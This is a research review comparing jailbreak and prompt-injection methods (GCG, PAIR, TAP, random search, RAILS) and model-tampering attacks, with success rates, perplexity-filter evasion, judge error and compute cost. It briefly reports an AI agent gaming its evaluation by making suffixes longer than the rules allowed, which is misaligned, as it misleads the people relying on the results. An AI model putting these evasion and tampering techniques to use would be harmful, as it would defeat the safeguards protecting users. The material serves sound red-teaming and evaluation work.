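Some suffixes optimised for a single request also work on many others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 GCG suffixes, each for a single request, for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. Most worked on more than 2% of the 741 test requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

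### Why gradients work less well on text than on images

GCG's ranking of tokens rests on a linear estimate:

L(eᵥ) ≈ L(e) + ∇L · (eᵥ − e)

where e is the current embedding. An estimate of this kind is reliable only close to e. Suppose that, along one direction, the loss changes by x²/2 − x at distance x from the current point. The slope at the start is −1, so the estimate for a step of 0.1 is a fall of 0.1, and the actual fall is 0.095. For a step of 3, the estimate is a fall of 3, but the loss actually rises by 1.5.

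Swapping one token for another is always a jump, because no text corresponds to the points in between. Xu and colleagues add that a token can rank highly just because its embedding is far away, even if it lies in a poor direction. Long jumps therefore tend to rank higher, even though the estimate is least reliable for them. *GlitchMiner* (2024) explains that GCG and AutoPrompt compensate for these errors by testing large batches of candidates. HotFlip, the 2017 method both build on, tested only its best guess at each step.

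Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how good the ranking is. They used GCG to find text that strongly activates particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, not to jailbreak it, but the method uses the same estimate for both. Among the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, those near the top were hardly more likely to bring an improvement than those near the bottom, but their improvements were larger and accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. In a sample from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among the tokens it ranked higher. So the gradient seems useful for ruling out most of the vocabulary and occasionally finding a very good swap, but poor at ordering the tokens that remain.

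They also ran GCG several times from the same starting text. The final activations typically differed by about a fifth of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. The runs had settled in different local minima, texts that no single swap the search tries can improve, although better texts exist. An attacker can restart the search, but a researcher who runs GCG once and fails learns little about whether a working suffix exists.

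A month before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* how misleading such failures can be. They used two text optimisers, ARCA and GBDA, to try to make chat models produce toxic words. On Vicuna, ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in about 1%. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, they tested the optimisers on problems that were known to have a solution. They put up to a million different token sequences in front of a Wikipedia passage and recorded which next tokens GPT-2 produced. When a token appeared about once in a million tries, they asked the optimisers to find any sequence that produced it.

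These puzzles were built so that brute force solves all of them. ARCA solved only 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%, rising to 30.6% and 9.5% with ten times as many tokens to work with. The optimisers' failure on Vicuna was therefore not evidence that Vicuna was safe.

The same researchers then attacked models that accept images. A pixel can be made very slightly brighter, so an attacker can take many small steps and compute a new gradient after each one. These attacks succeeded every time on every model they tried, within 500 steps. One of the models, Mini GPT-4, combines an image encoder with Vicuna, so the image attacks always worked on nearly the same language model that had withstood the text attacks.

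Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser would also succeed. GCG, which Carlini and Nasr helped to develop, soon confirmed this for Vicuna. But an image or an artificial embedding can put the model into states that no sequence of real tokens would produce, so an attack that works with these continuous inputs may have no text equivalent.

### When a low loss doesn't mean a harmful reply

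GCG's loss measures only the opening of the reply. GCG relies on a tendency Carlini and colleagues found, that a model which begins with harmful text usually continues with it. But Ben-Tov and colleagues saw that some of Gemma2-2B's replies to GCG suffixes agree to help in the first sentence and refuse in the second. Xu and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which a model that is asked for malicious code gives a function a dangerous name but writes harmless code inside it.

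Early studies often missed these cases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 29 listed phrases, most of them typical of refusals. This rule counts gibberish as a jailbreak and a fully harmful answer as a failure if it contains the word "illegal", which is on the list.

The ASR can depend heavily on how success is judged. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ASR of 93.3% for GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, when only the reply's opening was checked. With GPT-4o as judge, the ASR was 62.6%, about a third lower. A model this small may often agree to a request that it can't carry out.

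A suffix can also do more than lower the loss, which measures only how likely the model is to begin its reply with an agreeing opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied that opening themselves, GCG suffixes still produced more harmful replies than meaningless suffixes did.

The researchers traced the effect to the last few tokens before the reply, which the chat software adds to every prompt. In the upper layers of the model, these tokens took most of their information from the suffix and very little from the harmful request. When the researchers cut the connection between the suffix and these tokens, the attacks almost always failed. The suffixes with the strongest influence on these tokens also worked on the widest range of requests. This makes sense if suffixes work by reducing the request's influence on how the reply begins, since that would help with nearly any request. Weakening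 the effect inside the model at least halved the attacks' success rate and left the model almost as useful.

### How much later optimisers improve on GCG

GCG's results on Llama-2-7B, a model with fairly strong refusals, are unusually consistent across studies. Zou and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 56%, Xu and colleagues 54%, and Coalson and Hong 58%, although they used different sets of requests and different judges. These results are a reasonable baseline for later methods.

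Xu and colleagues' TAO-Attack succeeded on 100% of requests against Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, compared with 54%, 98% and 92% for GCG. I-GCG, an earlier improvement on GCG, also reached 100% on all three, so the researchers ran a harder comparison in which every search began from the same meaningless suffix. On Llama-2, TAO-Attack then succeeded on 92% of requests with an average of 305 steps, and I-GCG on 68% with an average of 604. The researchers checked successes with a phrase filter, then GPT-4 Turbo, then a human reader, so loose judging probably doesn't explain these figures.

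A bigger limitation is that the main tests used models with about 7 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024. Vicuna had little safety training, and Xu and colleagues note that Mistral's model card describes no built-in mechanism for refusing unsafe requests, so a high ASR on either is weak evidence that an attack can overcome safety training. On the larger Llama-2-13B, TAO-Attack's ASR was 67%, against 53% for I-GCG. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* also found that GCG succeeded less often on larger models. Small additional tests on Qwen3-8B don't show how well TAO-Attack would work on today's much larger models.

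A more recent target appears in *Claudini* (2026), where AI agents wrote new attack algorithms. The agents received the code and results of 33 existing methods, proposed changes, tested them on a fixed computing budget and repeated the process about 100 times. Their first target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It is a safety filter rather than a chat model, and the attack had to make it label a harmful request as safe. The final comparison gave every method the same amount of computation on 40 requests that the agents had not seen:

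| Method | Loss on the development request | Loss on new requests | ASR on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent-written, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent-written, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

(The I-GCG in this table is a different algorithm from the one that Xu and colleagues tested under the same name.)

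The methods with almost no loss on the development request did worst on new requests, but when loss was measured on the new requests, a lower loss went with a higher ASR in every row. In this experiment, the attacker's chosen text was the classifier's entire answer, so the model had no later part of the reply in which to change course. The gap between loss and success seems to come mainly from optimising only the opening of a reply.

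*Claudini* scored all methods on the plain loss, so it probably tested TAO's way of choosing tokens without its modified objective. This may explain why TAO came last despite its results on Llama-2. Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the objective matters more. Changing only how GCG chooses tokens raised its success on Llama-2 from 55% to 65%, and changing the objective as well raised it to 100%.

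The agents also developed algorithms on an artificial task, forcing small open models to print random tokens. The best of these were then tested on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The attack had to make the model print one particular word instead of following the user's instruction. The agents' best algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the strongest existing method reached 82% even after automatic tuning of its settings. The algorithms carried over from the small models, but each suffix was still computed from Meta-SecAlign's own gradients, so the result doesn't show whether finished suffixes transfer between models.

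Most of the agents' progress came from combining and tuning published ideas. Tuning alone cut the loss of the best existing method on the random-token task from 3.78 to 1.70. The advantage that papers report over GCG may therefore come partly from comparing a carefully tuned new method with GCG on its default settings. In one run against the safety filter, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the measure, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed. This sharply reduced the loss on the development request but didn't help on new requests.

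### What an attacker can change besides the prompt

An attacker who has the weights can also feed the model embeddings that match no real token, alter the activations while the model runs, or change the weights permanently. Researchers call all three model tampering. Artificial embeddings remove the main obstacle that GCG faces, because the attacker can again take small steps along the gradient, as with images.

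An attacker can disable refusal by erasing a single pattern in a model's activations, as Coalson and Hong did. They then trained models to refuse even with that pattern erased, found the new pattern the models relied on, erased that one too, and repeated the process. The resulting models had several independent ways of refusing, and six ordinary jailbreaks, including GCG and PAIR, succeeded against them only 1.6% of the time on average.

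Changes to the weights can be just as narrow. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, review studies in which researchers removed a model's refusals by switching off a few thousand neurons, with almost no effect on its general abilities. Their defence gradually switches off the same neurons during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without them. Afterwards, an attacker who switched off three times as many neurons as before had very little success. The defence made some attacks up to 90% less successful. Their threat model excludes retraining by an attacker, which is the hardest kind of tampering to resist.

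Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared tampering with prompts on a large scale. They took Llama-3-8B and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge rather than teach refusal. The knowledge in question was biology that could help someone make a weapon. Saving several versions from each method gave them 65 models, which they attacked with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering. The scores below come from a multiple-choice test on which guessing would give about 25%. Each row after the first shows the best version from one unlearning method:

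| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

ELM seems to have removed the knowledge completely when the model is tested without tampering, but after tampering the model scores as well as it did before the unlearning. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of further training were enough to undo every unlearning method that had left the model useful. TAR was harder to undo, but the models it produced had trouble writing fluent text.

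They also tested refusals in nine versions of Llama-3-8B, eight of which had received extra training to refuse harmful requests. All the safety-training methods were vulnerable to tampering, and retraining generally weakened refusals more than prompts did.

### Tampering as an upper bound

A search over prompts can show only that a model is at least as dangerous as the worst reply it found, because no one can try every prompt. Che and colleagues therefore recommend tampering as a stress test, under harsher conditions than the model is expected to face. Someone who can rewrite the weights should be able to make the model behave as if a successful jailbreak were always in place. If even that person can't bring out a dangerous ability, someone limited to prompts probably can't either.

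This upper bound is an estimate, because a tampering attack is also a limited search. In the unlearning experiments, the better of two retraining attacks matched or beat the best prompt on 64 of the 65 models. It matched or beat a separate prompt attack, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, on 60. On the original Llama-3-8B, the best prompt beat the best tampering attack by four percentage points. All the attacks also had to be universal, so prompts written for individual questions might have exceeded the bound more often.

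Retraining can also err in the other direction, overstating what a model knew by teaching it something new. Some of Che and colleagues' retraining attacks used biology papers, so part of the recovered score could in principle be new learning. New learning seems unlikely to explain most of the recovery, given how little training was involved, but it would be a more serious concern in a longer test.

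Tampering tests are clearly worthwhile for open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can tamper with them. Developers haven't always run these tests, though. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention any tampering tests.

These tests are of more doubtful value for closed services. A customer who can only send text can't retrain the model or switch off its neurons, so a test that assumes those powers may measure a danger the customer doesn't pose. Che and colleagues reply that the two kinds of attack are related. Models that were weak against some kinds of tampering, including changes to embeddings, also tended to be weak against prompts. When tampering results were added to predictions of the worst prompt attack, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest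 gain. This evidence all comes from versions of a single 8-billion-parameter model, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that tampering and prompts may work through different mechanisms.

The two defence papers offer some independent support. In both, models trained to withstand internal interventions also became more resistant to ordinary jailbreaks, which suggests that the two weaknesses are related.

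Still, a high upper bound doesn't help anyone choose between closed models. Tampering raised the score of nearly every unlearned model to between 57% and 71%, while the best prompt attacks left them all below 40%. Models can also rank differently under the two kinds of attack. RMU looks safer than representation rerouting under tampering (57% against 66%) but less safe under prompt attacks (34% against 28%). A company that kept its weights secret and offered no fine-tuning would therefore do better to choose representation rerouting.

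## Experiments that run both kinds on the same model

Researchers have compared GCG with text-only attacks since 2023, mostly on open chat models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Early studies disagreed about which kind of attack was stronger. Later ones suggest that the gradient adds little to GCG, and that much of the difference between attacks comes from other parts of the search.

### Early comparisons, 2023 to 2025

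Chao and colleagues tested PAIR and GCG on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests and GCG on 56%. On Llama-2-7B, the figures were 4% and 2%. PAIR took about 34 seconds to break a request on Vicuna, while GCG with its default settings ran for nearly two hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Chao and colleagues concluded that PAIR was competitive with GCG and far more efficient. Robey, one of PAIR's developers, repeats the comparison in the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) and stresses that GCG needs specialised hardware and much more memory. The gap in queries between the two methods means less than it appears to, because the 256,000 queries attributed to GCG are evaluations, not calls to the target model.

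An appendix to the PAIR paper gives a very different result for Llama 2. On 50 requests from AdvBench, the older test set that Zou and colleagues used for GCG, GCG succeeded on 54% and PAIR on 10%. Other studies put GCG's success on this model between about 32% and 58%, so the 2% result for GCG looks like the outlier. PAIR appeared to match GCG on Llama 2 in that test because both attacks almost completely failed.

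By early 2024 researchers had published many attacks but had few shared tests for ranking them. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. They wrote 510 harmful requests, 110 of them with an image, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. They also fixed replies at 512 tokens, because length alone could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30%.

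No model resisted all the attacks, though each attack had a low success rate on at least one model. GCG was the most effective method on models with strong refusals, such as Llama 2. In 2024, a reader could reasonably have concluded from these results that gradients were the best tool against a well-trained model.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B to resist GCG, updating a pool of GCG attacks as the model learned to refuse them. GCG then succeeded only 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on Llama-2-7B. The training helped less against PAIR and TAP, which use an attacker model to write prompts in ordinary sentences. A model can therefore resist GCG unusually well and still be fairly easy to jailbreak with such prompts. A developer who trains against one attack and tests with the same one will overestimate how well the model resists jailbreaks in general.

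*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions. Unlike the two earlier studies, it included Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion's random search, which is guided by token probabilities. Averaged over Vicuna, ChatGLM3, Llama 2 and Llama 3, random search succeeded on 92% of questions, GCG on about 60% and PAIR on 56%.

These success rates overstate the effect of the attacks, because Llama 3 gave answers that counted as harmful to 39% of the questions even when the researchers asked them without an attack. GCG raised this to 51% and PAIR to 46%, gains of 12 and 7 percentage points.

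Chu and colleagues nevertheless recommended that future research give lower priority to random search and similar methods. These methods start from handwritten prompts, so their results resemble one another and are easy to filter. One detector, PromptGuard, reduced random search's success rate to zero, while PAIR and TAP still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight tested defences in place. But an attacker who knows about a filter can search for text that passes it, and a study published the same summer measured how much that changes the ranking.

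### Five attacks and a filter for improbable text

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is to reject improbable text. On Vicuna, Chao and colleagues found that such a filter cut GCG's success from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. They had prepared both sets of prompts on an undefended model, without accounting for the filter.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a filter that works in the same way for every model. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and computer code. The probability that token w follows token v is then

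P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v)

where C(v, w) is the number of times the pair appears and C(v) is the number of times v appears. They added one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the data is very improbable but not impossible. The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and computes the perplexity of the seven pairs inside it:

PPL = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

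If every pair in the window had a probability of one in 1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000. The filter rejects a prompt if any window's perplexity is above 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of windows of ordinary text stay below. It rejected only one of the 300 English requests in the study, but it rejected 29% of the same requests when they were translated into German and 69% in Finnish, so a provider with customers around the world could not use it as it stands.

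The 300 requests came from HarmBench, and the targets were ten open models from the Llama, Gemma, Starling and Vicuna families, all given the safety instructions written for Llama 2. The researchers ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, random search and BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time using the model's probabilities. They then tried several ways of adapting each attack to avoid text that the filter would reject, and reported the best.

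| Attack | Average ASR, no filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with a handwritten template | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The 1% for GCG is the average of the results for the ten models. The paper prints 9%, which doesn't match them.)

Without adaptation, filters stopped random search and GCG but hardly affected PAIR, which matches the earlier finding (middle column). That finding was misleading, because random search lost only seven percentage points and GCG four once they were adapted to the filter (last column). Both still did better than the attacks designed to write natural text. The typical perplexity of a random-search suffix on Llama-2-7B fell from about 12 million to 36,000, just under the filter's limit.

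Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks based on discrete optimisation, which search over individual tokens, significantly outperform attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. Their results support this for random search and, less strongly, for GCG, which beat PAIR on nine of the ten models. They don't show that white-box attacks beat black-box ones. Random search uses the probability of one output token and a human-written template, and never computes a gradient. GCG, the only attack in the study that needs the weights, came a distant second to random search, and AutoDAN beat it on four models.

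PAIR was also limited to 20 conversations of three rounds each, or at most 60 calls to the target model per request, while random search could try up to 100,000 changes. PAIR's attacker model was Mixtral, and a stronger one might have done better. Boreiko and colleagues note that the measured effort for random search leaves out the human work that went into the template, and that developers are likely to patch any template that becomes well known.

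Meta's newer Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Llama-2-7B under GCG, which succeeded on 10% of requests against the newer model and 36% against the older one. It looked less safe under adapted random search, which succeeded on 96% against the newer model and 63% against the older one. Both results can be accurate, since training that protects a model against gibberish suffixes may not protect it against a persuasive template.

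Gemma-7B was the hardest target for random search, which had a 46% success rate against it. The search quickly made the desired first token very probable, but the model often refused immediately after writing it. Zou and colleagues had avoided one-token targets for GCG.

Boreiko and colleagues ran further tests on 50 requests against Llama-2-7B. With a stricter threshold that passes only 95% of ordinary windows, adapted random search rarely succeeded on more than 25% of requests, but the filter would also reject many legitimate users' prompts. They also tried a filter that uses Llama 2 itself to measure perplexity. The adapted attack still succeeded on 62% of requests, the same as with the simple word-pair filter, but the typical search took about four and a half times as much computation. They warn that a defence of this kind can look strong just because researchers stop their attacks too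 early.

Several of these studies include Llama-2-7B, which allows a rough comparison:

| Study | GCG | PAIR | Random search with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues, JailbreakBench | 2% | 4% | not tested |
| Chao and colleagues, AdvBench | 54% | 10% | not tested |
| Chu and colleagues | 56% | 48% | 88% |
| Boreiko and colleagues, no filter | 36% | 4% | 82% |

Random search came first by a wide margin in both studies that included it. PAIR's results range from 4% to 48%, too widely to call it simply weak or strong on this model. Differences in budgets and scoring probably explain much of the variation.

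### Removing the gradient from GCG

The 61-point gap between random search and GCG doesn't measure the effect of gradients alone, because the two attacks also differ in their templates, objectives and number of steps. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) removes most of these differences. Its method, RAILS, is close to GCG without the gradient. At each step, RAILS makes a large batch of random token swaps in the suffix, measures how probable each altered suffix makes a chosen opening of the model's reply, and keeps the best one. It uses no template and no attacker model.

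In the fairest test, on Llama-2-7B, GCG and the basic version of RAILS each searched for a 20-token suffix with 250,000 evaluations and submitted a single final prompt. RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5 points), a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

The full version of RAILS reached about 80% with the same number of evaluations. It adds a stricter loss, which heavily penalises a suffix if the model's most likely output departs from the chosen opening at any point. But most of the improvement came from a better choice of final prompt. RAILS records every candidate it evaluates and, at the end, picks 100 of them, half with the lowest loss and half from different stages of the search. It then uses a judge to identify which of these produce harmful replies. The candidates with the lowest loss tend to be near-copies of one another, so if one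 fails, the rest are likely to fail too.

GCG also evaluates hundreds of thousands of candidates and discards nearly all of them, so an attacker could add the same selection step to it. The 80% is therefore not evidence of an advantage over gradients, and is better read as further evidence that a low loss does not reliably predict a harmful reply. Nurlanov and colleagues also report 90.2% for RAILS on Llama 2 against 43.9% for GCG, but they took GCG's figure from earlier papers, so the test with equal numbers of evaluations deserves more weight.

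The RAILS results help explain why random search did so well in the study by Boreiko and colleagues. In RAILS, random search without a template performed about as well as GCG on Llama-2-7B, while Boreiko and colleagues used a template and reached 82%. The template probably accounts for much of random search's lead over GCG in their study, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different requests and budgets. Running GCG inside the same template would have tested this directly, but Boreiko and colleagues ran it only in its original form.

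### GCG and TAP against AI agents

In a more recent comparison, Hofer and colleagues tested prompt injection. They chose five ordinary tasks and four malicious ones in each of AgentDojo's four simulated settings: office work, banking, travel booking and team messaging. Pairing the ordinary and malicious tasks within each setting gave 80 test cases. For each case they ran every attack four times from different starting points and tried each resulting injection six times. AgentDojo then checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted, so success didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reply.

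The researchers worked hard to make GCG succeed. It did badly when its target was the exact tool call, because a tool call is long and one wrong character breaks it. They therefore changed the target to a plain sentence in which the agent agrees to act. They also tested several positions for the optimised tokens and used the best, which succeeded about 14% of the time in the office setting, compared with about 3% for the worst. Each run had 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or about 205,000 evaluations.

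On Qwen3-4B, a small open model released in 2025, TAP did roughly twice as well as GCG:

| | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, injection made for one case | 23.0% | 44.6% |
| Time per run | 1.5 hours | 0.6 hours |
| ASR, one universal injection | 24.1% | 45.2% |
| Time per run | 21.9 hours | 2.4 hours |

Universal GCG is slow because it evaluates candidates on all 18 of its training cases. The times for TAP leave out a large amount of computation because its attacker model, GPT-5, ran on OpenAI's hardware.

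A plain, unoptimised instruction succeeded about 25% of the time in team messaging and 20% in banking, but almost never in the other two settings. Its success rate averaged about 11% across the four settings; GCG roughly doubled that rate and TAP roughly quadrupled it. TAP's advantage over GCG varied by setting. TAP succeeded about 67% of the time in team messaging, but in the office setting universal GCG did at least as well as universal TAP.

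Hofer and colleagues think TAP won because an injection's meaning matters more than its exact tokens. A language model can generate a plausible reason for the agent to change course, while GCG has to find one by chance, token by token. This fits the results, but TAP's lead also depends on a good attacker model. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, universal TAP's success rate fell to 10.7%, well below GCG's. The experiment therefore shows that TAP with a frontier attacker model beats GCG on Qwen3-4B, but not that text-only attacks beat white-box ones in general.

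They also tested whether the gradient itself helps. In the messaging and office settings, they replaced the tokens that GCG's gradient suggests with random ones and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The random version succeeded in about 33% of runs and standard GCG in about 25%. At least one of four runs succeeded in about 67% of cases for the random version and 50% for standard GCG. These two settings contain only 40 cases, so the random version's lead could easily be chance, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large benefit from gradients.

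It makes sense that the gradient matters so little here, since GCG checks the exact loss of every candidate before it accepts one, and Cardoso and colleagues had found that the gradient is poor at ordering the candidates it rates highest. Hofer and colleagues attribute the result to the problem's many local minima, which they say make following the local slope no better than exploring at random.

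Two tests on different tasks and models support the finding, so I expect it to hold for standard GCG on other small models too.

This is weaker evidence about newer optimisers. TAO-Attack, for example, succeeds far more often than GCG on Llama 2, and neither test compared TAO-Attack with a random version of itself.

An ordinary chatbot customer can't run these attacks even without the gradient step. The random versions still need the exact probability that the model's reply will start with words the attacker has chosen, and the strongest closed models do not return that probability. On an open model, the attacker already has the weights, so the random versions only save the computation of gradients.

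### How often the judges are wrong

All the jailbreak results above depend on a judge, and Boreiko and colleagues measured how reliable several judges are. Two of the researchers independently labelled 2,000 replies from four models without knowing which attack or model had produced them. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the reply was harmful and relevant to the request.

| Judge | Accuracy | Failed attacks counted as successes | Successes missed |
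|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge, based on Llama-2-13B | 92% | 4% | 18% |
| Llama-3-70B, new instructions | 91% | 10% | 6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 91% | 8% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 89% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama-3-70B, JailbreakBench's instructions | 84% | 3% | 42% |
| Llama Guard | 77% | 8% | 52% |

Rewriting the instructions for Llama-3-70B as a judge cut the share of successful attacks it missed from 42% to 6%. Two studies that both name Llama-3-70B as their judge may therefore have measured quite different things.

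These error rates make it possible to estimate how much a judge distorts an ASR. If t is the true success rate, m is the share of successes the judge misses and f is the share of failures it accepts, the measured rate is

ASR = (1 − m) · t + f · (1 − t)

Boreiko and colleagues used HarmBench's judge, which misses 18% of successful attacks (m) and counts 4% of failed attacks as successes (f). An attack that never works would therefore score about 4%, the same as PAIR's score on Llama-2-7B. Correcting the averages in the same way raises GCG from 28% to about 31% and lowers PAIR from 13% to about 12%, so GCG still has the higher average.

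The calculation differs for random search because the judge checked replies from up to ten points in each search. If its errors were independent, ten failed replies would produce at least one false success about 34% of the time. Even in that bad case, a measured success rate of 89% would mean a true rate of about 83%, so judge error can't explain why random search came first.

Errors by the judge could explain the result for Llama 2 in the first comparison of PAIR and GCG. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge, and in their own check it counted 7% of failed attacks as successes. The reported success rates, 4% for PAIR and 2% for GCG, are both below that error rate. Even with a perfect judge, a difference of two requests out of 100 would be too small to interpret.

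In the agent experiments, the judge that guided TAP's search, GPT-5-mini, was not used for the final score. On Qwen3-4B it accepted every attack that worked, but only 52.3% of the attacks it accepted had worked, and its overall accuracy was 53.1%. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the attacks in the sample, probably in part because TAP stops searching once the judge accepts an attack. TAP therefore beat GCG with a judge that could barely distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, and a better judge might have widened the gap. If Hofer and colleagues had also used this judge for the final results, they would have reported nearly twice as many successes for TAP as there were.

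### How far small open models can represent larger ones

Experiments like these can show which algorithm finds more working attacks on a particular model under the same conditions, but the models tested are a narrow sample. All ten targets in the study by Boreiko and colleagues have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and RAILS's controlled test used one model from 2023. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG and TAP directly only on Qwen3-4B. They also ran GCG on Gemma3-4B but could not run TAP because no available software supported tool calls for that model.

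Size alone may not matter much. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and resistance to attack within six families of models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they found large differences between families. They concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. Results from Llama 2 or Qwen3-4B may therefore not apply to a company's newest model, which differs from them in training as well as size.

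TAP's success rate fell from about 45% on Qwen3-4B to under 5% on GPT-5, a frontier model, and different kinds of injection worked on the two models. Qwen3-4B often obeyed text that merely claimed authority over it, sometimes on the first attempt. GPT-5 usually ignored such commands and carried on with the user's task. The injections that succeeded against it looked like a normal part of that task, such as payment details in a bill the user had asked the agent to read. GPT-5 also tended to ask the user for more details before acting, which stopped many attacks that had partly worked. An attack can therefore score well on Qwen3-4B by finding crude commands that would be of little use against GPT-5.

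An attack with a low average success rate can still succeed at least once on many test cases. On GPT-5, the single-case and universal versions of TAP had almost the same ASR, the usual measure, but over four runs the universal version succeeded at least once in 30% of the test cases and the single-case version in about 14%. An attacker who needs only one success would therefore prefer the universal version.

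GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-5, but its suffixes were prepared on small open models, while TAP could test its injections on GPT-5 itself. TAP's lead on GPT-5 reflects this difference in access. Only OpenAI could test how well GCG would do with GPT-5's weights.

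## Comparisons at equal cost

A single attack success rate (ASR) does not show how much effort the attack took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that both have an ASR of 100% after ten attempts, though one complied on the first attempt and the other only on the tenth. Comparing different attacks is harder still, because one attempt can require far more resources than another.

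### Three kinds of cost

An attacker can spend computation, calls to the target model and calls to an attacker model. A method that saves on one often spends more of another:

| Attack | Computation | Target calls | Attacker-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on a surrogate | Very high | None until the text is finished | None |
| Random search guided by token probabilities | High | Up to thousands | None |
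| Best-of-N | One reply per attempt | Up to thousands | None |
| PAIR and TAP | Low to moderate | Usually tens | One or more per candidate |
| Handwritten templates | One reply per template | One per template | None |

Computation matters most to attackers who run every model on their own hardware. If the target is a hosted service, the provider runs the target model and the attacker pays by the token.

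Rate limits and account bans make calls to the target model the scarcest resource on a hosted service. He et al. include refusals, blocked replies and any replies the attack uses to warm up in their count of calls.

Calls to an attacker model carry less risk. An attacker can run a small open model privately, with no provider to count the calls or close the account. A stronger hosted model may write better prompts, but its provider can refuse the requests or ban the customer.

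### What one step costs

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure cost in FLOPs, adding up the work of every model involved. A model with N parameters needs about 2 · N · L FLOPs to process L tokens, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. One attempt with a template then costs

c(template) = 2 · N · r + 2 · J · j

where N and J are the numbers of parameters in the target and the judge, r is the length of the reply and j is the length of the text the judge reads. PAIR also needs an attacker model with A parameters, which processes a tokens:

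c(PAIR) = c(template) + 2 · A · a

For GCG, the researchers tested 128 altered suffixes per step, a quarter of the usual number:

c(GCG) = (128 + 3) · 2 · N · s + c(template)

Here s is the length of the request plus the suffix. The 3 covers the gradient, which they count as two ordinary passes through the model plus one more for GCG's extra operations. This version of GCG also generates and judges a reply at every step, so ten steps use ten target calls.

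The midpoints of the paper's ranges for average length are about 100 tokens for s, 250 for r and 2,000 for j. At these lengths, if the target and the judge each have 8 billion parameters, the reply takes 4 TFLOPs (trillion FLOPs), the judge 32 and GCG's search about 210. A template attempt therefore takes 36 TFLOPs in total, and a GCG step takes 246.

The paper's results don't match these figures. For the base version of Tulu3-8B, which has had no safety training, the results table lists 9.2 TFLOPs for templates and 59.3 for GCG. Each total is about a quarter of the compute for one step of that attack, but it should be at least as large, because every attack takes at least one step.

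The most likely explanation is that the paper gives lengths in characters but labels them as tokens. English text has roughly four characters per token, and dividing the worked figures by four gives 9 and 61 TFLOPs, very close to the values in the table. The judge also received at most 2,500 characters of request and reply, or about 600 tokens. Even with its instructions added, its input is well short of the 1,800 to 2,200 tokens stated in the paper.

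If this is right, the table is correct and the stated lengths are too long. The comparison between attacks hardly changes either way, since a GCG step takes 6.8 times as much compute as a template attempt by the formula and 6.4 times as much by the table. GCG also took longer to run, needing three to ten hours for 200 requests on one GPU, while PAIR and templates each took half an hour to an hour.

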